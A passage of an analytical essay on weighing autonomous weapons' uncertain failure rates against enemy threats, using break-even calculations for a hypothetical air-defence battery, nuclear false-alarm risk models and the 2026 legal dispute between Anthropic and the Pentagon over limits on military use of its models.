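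Much of this dispute concerns senior reviews and testing time. Dropping a redundant signature would probably do little harm, but cutting the jamming trials would remove the only direct evidence of how the battery performs in its most dangerous condition. The revised text will be easier to judge once it is clear whether it cuts reviews or tests. The staff cuts at DOT&E are already harder to defend, even on grounds of speed, because GAO's proposals for faster testing need skilled testers from the start of a programme.

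### Proposals in Congress

Some senators want to put the main requirements into law, where a defense secretary could not change them alone. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes the Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the fiscal 2027 defense bill, completed on 10 June. The draft would write the directive's review process into law, add criteria for testing, and require weapons to let operators intervene. It would also ban the use of autonomy or AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

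The draft would make DOT&E responsible for ensuring that autonomous weapons work against adaptive adversaries. This returns to the stronger verb used in 2012. But the Pentagon's budget request for the same year would cut the office's funding by two-thirds.

The most useful proposal for estimating failure rates is a central repository of system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Near misses are especially valuable because they are far more common than accidents and often go unreported. The repository alone would not provide the denominator for a failure rate, but the draft also requires weapons to keep records of how they select targets. If the battery's records included every aircraft that it tracked and left alone, its owners could calculate failure rates in service separately for jammed and unjammed tracks.

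## How can a poorly known failure risk be weighed against an enemy threat?

Commanders who leave an unproven weapon switched off also take a risk, because enemy missiles may get through. Parts of that threat are as uncertain as the weapon's failure rate. Other parts are better known, since intelligence agencies can count an enemy's missiles and calculate their flight times. The invented battery's testers can offer only an upper bound on its failure rate, and that bound depends on how much the enemy jams.

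### Is the threat really better known?

A threat estimate combines judgements about what weapons the enemy has, whether it will use them, and how well they will work in war. Flight times are the easiest part to estimate because they follow from physics. An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to reach its target.

Even counting missiles was difficult before good satellite photographs were available. In June 1961 US intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union had 50 to 100 launchers for intercontinental missiles, and the US Air Force thought there were more. By September, with much better satellite photographs, the estimate had fallen to between 10 and 25, and the true number was probably lower still. The United States, not the Soviet Union, was ahead in the "missile gap" that had featured in the 1960 presidential election.

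Forecasts of what other countries will do can be accurate. *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) scored 1,514 forecasts about the Middle East and Africa by Canadian government analysts. A typical forecast gave a one-in-ten chance that either of two countries would decide to launch an offensive war within six months. The analysts judged the actual outcome more likely than not in 94% of cases. The study's figures imply that someone who always predicted the more common outcome would have been right only about 60% of the time. The analysts were also too cautious, since events they called likely happened even more often than they predicted.

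Mandel and Barnes left out about 20% of the numerical forecasts because their outcomes were ambiguous, but accuracy was still good when they included those cases with intermediate scores. A follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, examined 3,622 forecasts and found no support for the idea that the analysts did well mainly because the topics were easy. The analysts did much better than Tetlock's political experts. However, the evidence covers political events, many of them fairly common, not surprise attacks or the performance of untried weapons.

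The parts of a threat estimate can differ greatly in quality. Before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the Americans were right about Russia's forces and intentions but badly wrong about how the war would go. Satellites showed Russian forces gathering near the border, and American and British officials correctly warned that Russia would invade, while French intelligence thought the cost would deter it. But General Mark Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, reportedly told members of Congress that Kyiv could fall within 72 hours of a full-scale invasion. Russian troops never took the city, and they withdrew from the area around it after about five weeks.

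### The break-even failure rate

A commander can compare the two dangers by finding the battery's break-even failure rate, at which it causes as much harm as it prevents. Suppose an operator has to approve each shot in manual mode, while in automatic mode the battery fires unless the operator intervenes. Planners expect the enemy to fire 40 missiles during the campaign. The battery would stop 32 in manual mode and 36 in automatic mode, and each missile that gets through would kill 25 people. Automatic mode would therefore save 4 × 25 = 100 more lives than manual mode.

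The break-even failure rate is

lives saved / (non-hostile tracks × deaths per unintended engagement)

If each unintended engagement destroys a friendly fighter and kills its crew of two, this is 100 / (10,000 × 2) = 0.5%, or 50 unintended engagements in the campaign. The next step is to check whether the evidence shows that the failure rate is below 0.5%.

The 3,000 clean test tracks gave a pooled upper bound of 0.1% on the rate of unintended engagements, so the battery passes if the campaign resembles the tests. At that rate, it would kill 20 people and save 100. But the 30 jammed tracks gave an upper bound of 9.5%, far above break-even. If the enemy jams half of the campaign's tracks, the tests can't rule out 475 unintended engagements and 950 deaths.

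The number of people on board makes a large difference:

| Deaths per unintended engagement | Break-even number in the campaign | Break-even failure rate | Clean tracks needed for 95% confidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 (fighter) | 50 | 1 in 200 | 600 |
| 10 (small transport aircraft) | 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
| 200 (airliner) | 0.5 | 1 in 20,000 | 60,000 |

At 100 test tracks a day, the tests in the last row would take 20 months. In practice, unintended engagements might hit both fighters and airliners. If a share *s* of them hit airliners, the average number of deaths per engagement is 2 + 198*s*. The pooled bound then passes only if *s* is no more than about 4%, so the team needs to know which aircraft the software misidentifies as well as how often.

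The comparison also has to include the mistakes people would make in manual mode. If the crew would shoot down an airliner on one track in 20,000, the break-even rate for automatic mode doubles to one in 10,000, and the number of clean tracks needed falls to 30,000. Crews do make this mistake, as the crew of the Vincennes did when it shot down the Iranian airliner, but their failure rate is often no better known than the software's.

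These calculations count every death equally, which many people would reject. If a commander considers a death caused by the battery five times as bad as one caused by an enemy missile, the break-even rate for fighters falls from 0.5% to 0.1%, which is exactly the pooled bound. A favourable result also does not make an unlawful attack lawful.

### Ranges and ambiguity

The figure of 100 lives is as open to doubt as the failure rate. Satellites may have counted the launchers correctly, but the enemy decides how many missiles to fire, and nobody has seen automatic mode in a real raid. Here are some plausible ranges:

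| Part of the estimate | Low | Central | High |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Missiles fired | 20 | 40 | 60 |
| Extra share that automatic mode stops | 5% | 10% | 15% |
| Deaths per missile that gets through | 10 | 25 | 40 |
| Lives saved | 10 | 100 | 360 |

For fighters, the break-even failure rate ranges from 0.05% to 1.8%. The pooled bound of 0.1% is below most of that range but above its lowest values. Under heavy jamming, the failure rate could be anywhere from zero to 9.5%, which may be above or below break-even, so the evidence doesn't settle the choice.

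People weighing a poorly known failure risk against an enemy threat may favour whichever danger seems better known, a tendency called ambiguity aversion. The economist Daniel Ellsberg described it in 1961 with two urns of 100 balls. One holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and the other holds red and black balls in unknown proportions. Many people prefer to bet on the first urn whether red or black wins. No single estimate of the second urn's proportions can justify this, because if red is less likely than 50%, black must be more likely.

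A commander might likewise reject automatic mode just because its failure rate is unfamiliar. This would be a poor reason if the number of lives lost in manual mode is just as uncertain. A better reason for caution is that an enemy can look for the conditions in which the battery fails, whereas nobody changes the balls in Ellsberg's urn after seeing the bet.

Planners should give numerical ranges. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, a Pentagon review put the chance of success at about 30%, but the Joint Chiefs of Staff described it to President Kennedy as "a fair chance". Kennedy took this to mean the odds were good.

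### Errors in the comparison

People can reach opposite conclusions from the same evidence by using a best guess for one danger and a worst case for the other. A supporter of automatic mode might compare 360 lives saved with zero unintended engagements in the tests, while a critic might compare 10 lives saved with 950 deaths. A fairer comparison uses the same kind of estimate for both dangers. For example, the assessor who began with no idea of the failure rate under jamming expects about 156 unintended engagements if the enemy jams half of the tracks. On that estimate, automatic mode would kill about 312 people and save about 100.

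Planners may also leave out a risk because nobody has measured it, which in effect treats it as zero. The test team never tried the battery in a dense raid, so the tests provide no useful bound on the risk there. A planner who can't estimate that risk could still show how high it would have to be to change the decision, or forbid automatic mode in dense raids until someone has tested it there.

**The threat and the failure rate tend to rise together.** The enemy is likely to jam hardest when it fires its missiles. An analyst who weighs the lives saved on the worst day of the war against a failure rate from peacetime traffic will therefore probably underestimate the risk. Jamming may also reduce the benefit. Suppose automatic mode stops only one extra missile under heavy jamming, instead of four. With half of the tracks jammed, the break-even failure rate on those tracks falls from 1% to 0.25%.

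Finally, automation may change what the enemy does. If the enemy learns that the battery fires on its own, it might try to provoke mistakes by jamming half of the tracks instead of a tenth. That would lower the break-even failure rate on jammed tracks from 5% to 1%, without any change in the software. But an enemy might also fire fewer missiles at a defence that stops 90% of them.

### Which test could change the decision?

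More testing helps the commander only if some possible result would change the commander's choice. Suppose the enemy jams half of the tracks, the battery errs only on jammed tracks, and each unintended engagement kills two people. The commander will use manual mode unless the upper bound falls below break-even.

| New evidence | Could it justify automatic mode? |
| --- | --- |
| 3,000 more clean tracks without jamming | No, because the bound for jammed tracks stays at 9.5% |
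| 270 more clean jammed tracks | Yes, because the bound falls to 1%, the break-even rate |
| Proof that the enemy can jam no more than 5% of tracks | Yes, because even at the 9.5% bound the battery would kill about 95 people |
| A more exact count of enemy launchers | No, because even 360 lives saved is well below 950 deaths |

The second test would take about three days. The assessor who began with no idea of the failure rate under jamming thinks there is only a 10% chance that all 270 tracks will be clean. But an assessor who compares expected deaths, instead of requiring 95% confidence, would choose automatic mode after as many as two failures, and the chance of two or fewer is about 28%. Averaged over every possible result, the test would save about 10 lives per campaign, while 3,000 more ordinary tracks would save none.

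Changing how the crew uses the battery may be quicker than testing it. Suppose the crew turns on automatic mode only during raids, when 500 of the 10,000 non-hostile tracks are in the area. If automatic mode still stops four extra missiles, the break-even rate rises from 0.5% to 10%, slightly above the 9.5% bound. Testing in dense raids then becomes more important, because the battery would fire automatically only in those conditions. The engineers could also block automatic fire in civil air corridors to make a hit on an airliner less likely, but the enemy could send missiles along the same corridors.

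### Estimates of inadvertent nuclear war

Researchers have made similar comparisons for a much larger danger, inadvertent nuclear war, which starts when leaders mistake a false alarm for an attack and launch what they believe is a counter-attack. A country that can launch quickly is less likely to lose its missiles in a surprise attack, but it has less time to discover that a warning is false.

Wallace, Crissey and Sennott (1986), in *Accidental Nuclear War*, combined a model of the sequence from warning to launch with US data on false alarms. They concluded that if the superpowers were ready to launch on warning, a false alarm severe enough to trigger an attack would occur in about half of lengthy crises. They did not estimate how often such crises happen, so this figure is not a yearly risk of war.

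Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, filled in more of the calculation with a fault tree. They gave each uncertain input a range and drew 10,000 random combinations. These are some of the main inputs, including several from the supplement, Barrett, Baum and Hostetler's *Appendix and Supplement to “Analyzing and Reducing the Risks”* (2013):

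| Input | Range | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of a US–Russian crisis in a year | 0 to 6%, most likely 2% | One to three crises in 50 years |
| Length of a crisis | 13 to 30 days | Cuban Missile Crisis |
| Alarms in each country that suggest a possible attack | 43 to 255 a year | US records, 1977–1983 |
| Average time to resolve an alarm | 1 to 6 minutes | Earlier models, including that of Wallace and colleagues |
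| Chance that leaders launch on a serious false warning in a crisis | 0 to 100% | No known case |

The model assumes that the chance of an alarm remaining unresolved falls exponentially over time. If resolving an alarm takes *y* minutes on average and leaders have *w* minutes to decide, the chance that they must decide before it is resolved is e^(−*w*/*y*). Suppose *y* is 3.5 minutes. During a crisis, American leaders might have about 20 minutes to respond to an apparent attack by land-based missiles, so the chance would be 0.3%. They might have about 3 minutes if the apparent attack came from a submarine near the coast, so the chance would be roughly 40%.

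In the main version of the model, the yearly probability of inadvertent nuclear war has a median of 0.9% and a mean of 2%. The 90% range runs from 0.02% to 7%, a factor of 350. If leaders would never launch on a false alarm outside a crisis, the median falls to 0.3%, and the range runs from 0.001% to 5%, a factor of 5,000.

The historical record does little to narrow these ranges. Barrett and colleagues point out that 37 years without such a war rule out, with 95% confidence, a yearly probability above about 8%. A run that long had about a 72% chance at their median estimate and more than a 99% chance at the bottom of their range, so the absence of war is only weak evidence for the lower figure.

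Martin Hellman, an engineer, put the yearly risk of deterrence failing from all causes at around 1%, close to the 0.9% median. But Barrett and colleagues took their estimate of how often crises occur from Hellman's work, and several other inputs from Wallace and colleagues. The models could therefore share the same mistakes, so their agreement provides less support than it seems to. *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018) later collected 60 historical incidents but gave no overall probability, because people disagree about how close many of them came to war.

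The nuclear model also shows how the risk of failure can rise with the enemy threat. It assumes that in calm periods, both satellites and radars must indicate an attack before leaders consider launching. In a crisis, one kind of sensor may be enough, and officers may treat a sensor that stops working as a sign of attack. Accepting weaker evidence is somewhat reasonable because a real attack is more likely in a crisis, but it also makes a false alarm more dangerous.

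The model is more useful for comparing policies than for estimating the total risk. If both countries credibly kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, the median yearly risk would fall from 0.9% to 0.3%. If each secretly lowered its alert level half of the time, the risk would fall to about 0.5%. Many of the uncertain inputs affect the estimated risk both with and without these changes, so the proportional reduction is less uncertain than the total risk.

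The same model gives a break-even figure for staying on full alert. If half-time alert would halve the risk across the whole range, full alert adds between 0.01 and 3.5 percentage points to the yearly chance of inadvertent war. To be worthwhile, full alert would have to reduce the yearly chance of an equally destructive deliberate attack by more than that. The model doesn't estimate this reduction, and it is hard to see how anyone could measure it well enough to settle the question.

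### Scharre and the case for speed

Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, published by CNAS, agrees that armies have to count the danger of not using autonomous weapons. Scharre says that more than 30 countries have supervised air and missile defences, and considers their value clear because a large attack could overwhelm human operators. Scharre considers the benefit of fully autonomous weapons, which nobody can stop in time, less clear, and argues that because failures are inevitable over a long enough period, the military need must be "quite high" to justify using them.

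People also fail, so inevitable failures are not by themselves a decisive objection to an autonomous weapon. Scharre's stronger point is that the weapon may repeat its mistake before anyone can stop it. If one fault makes the battery fire on ten friendly fighters in quick succession, each failure kills 20 people instead of two. The break-even failure rate then falls from 0.5% to 0.05%, so the pooled bound of 0.1% is no longer low enough. Requiring a person to approve each shot would limit this damage if that person has accurate information and enough time.

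Scharre also warns that small probabilities can be misleading. A one-in-10,000 chance of hitting a friendly aircraft sounds safe, but over millions of encounters it would mean hundreds of accidents. These figures are illustrative; Patriot made two mistaken engagements in Iraq. Estimates can also depend on who makes them. When the physicist Richard Feynman investigated the 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger, he found that NASA's engineers tended to put the risk of losing a shuttle at about one in 100, while managers put it at about one in 100,000. NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, in 2003, and the programme ended with two losses in 135 flights.

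Scharre writes that a weaker military, or a state fighting for survival, may reasonably accept more risk. This fits the break-even method, because a country that expects missiles to kill thousands of people can tolerate a higher failure rate than one that expects few attacks. A country under such a threat may also have less time to test.

Supporters of faster fielding put more weight on the harm from waiting. Deptula, a retired US Air Force general, argues in *An Operational Perspective on the Ethics of the Use of Autonomous Weapons* that restrictions would probably weaken national security and put more lives at risk. Frank Kendall, then the Pentagon's acquisition chief, said in 2016 that rivals would be less constrained and that the United States would be at a fundamental disadvantage if it held back. The White House took a similar view in its June 2026 memorandum.

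They are right that delay can lead to deaths. But a rival's autonomous weapons strengthen the case for American automation only as far as it would reduce the harm those weapons cause. Automating the battery would reduce that harm directly, because faster missiles leave a crew less time to respond. The case is weaker for a weapon that hunts targets far from friendly forces, where a commander may be able to wait for human approval. Speed also adds risk. Scharre warns that if each side automates to keep up with the other, their systems could escalate a conflict before people can intervene.

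### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 reliability became part of a legal dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, one of its AI suppliers. Anthropic had signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. While negotiating how the military could use its Claude models, Anthropic sought assurances that they would not be used for fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. The Pentagon, which the administration now calls the Department of War, wanted to use the models for all lawful purposes.

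On 26 February, Anthropic's chief executive set out the company's position in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). He called frontier AI systems "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". He supported partially autonomous weapons and said fully autonomous ones might eventually prove critical to national defence. According to the statement, Anthropic offered to work with the department to improve reliability, but the department did not accept.

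The Pentagon's case was mainly about who should set limits on Claude's use. It said it did not intend to use Claude for either purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. But it refused to let a supplier set those limits. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* quotes the acting attorney general, Todd Blanche, as saying that the military needs full access to models built into its sensitive systems and that operational control does not belong to a technology company.

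Thayer (2026) makes a related argument for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*. Thayer objects to the operational uncertainty created when a supplier of essential AI keeps control over lawful military uses. This is also a reliability problem, because the military might miss planned engagements if a supplier could refuse a use during a war. Anthropic would reply that a model that fires on the wrong aircraft is also an operational risk.

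On 27 February the defense secretary ordered the department to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The company challenged the decision in two courts because the government had relied on separate laws. In August a federal judge in San Francisco set aside one designation. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) called the government's record justifying its actions "slim". Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) reports that a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one on 25 September.

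According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the majority held that balancing the risks of new technology was part of the secretary's responsibility. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear it.

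The rulings concern the government's legal powers, not the models' reliability. Amodei's statement gives no failure rate, and "not reliable enough" has no precise meaning without a particular weapon, its task, and the performance of the people it would replace. The Pentagon's demand for all lawful uses doesn't specify these either. For a battery run by a language model, the two sides could agree on every test result and still disagree about whether to use it while the upper bound on its failure rate remains above break-even. Anthropic would withhold the model until somebody had shown that it was reliable enough, while the Pentagon wants to make that judgement itself.
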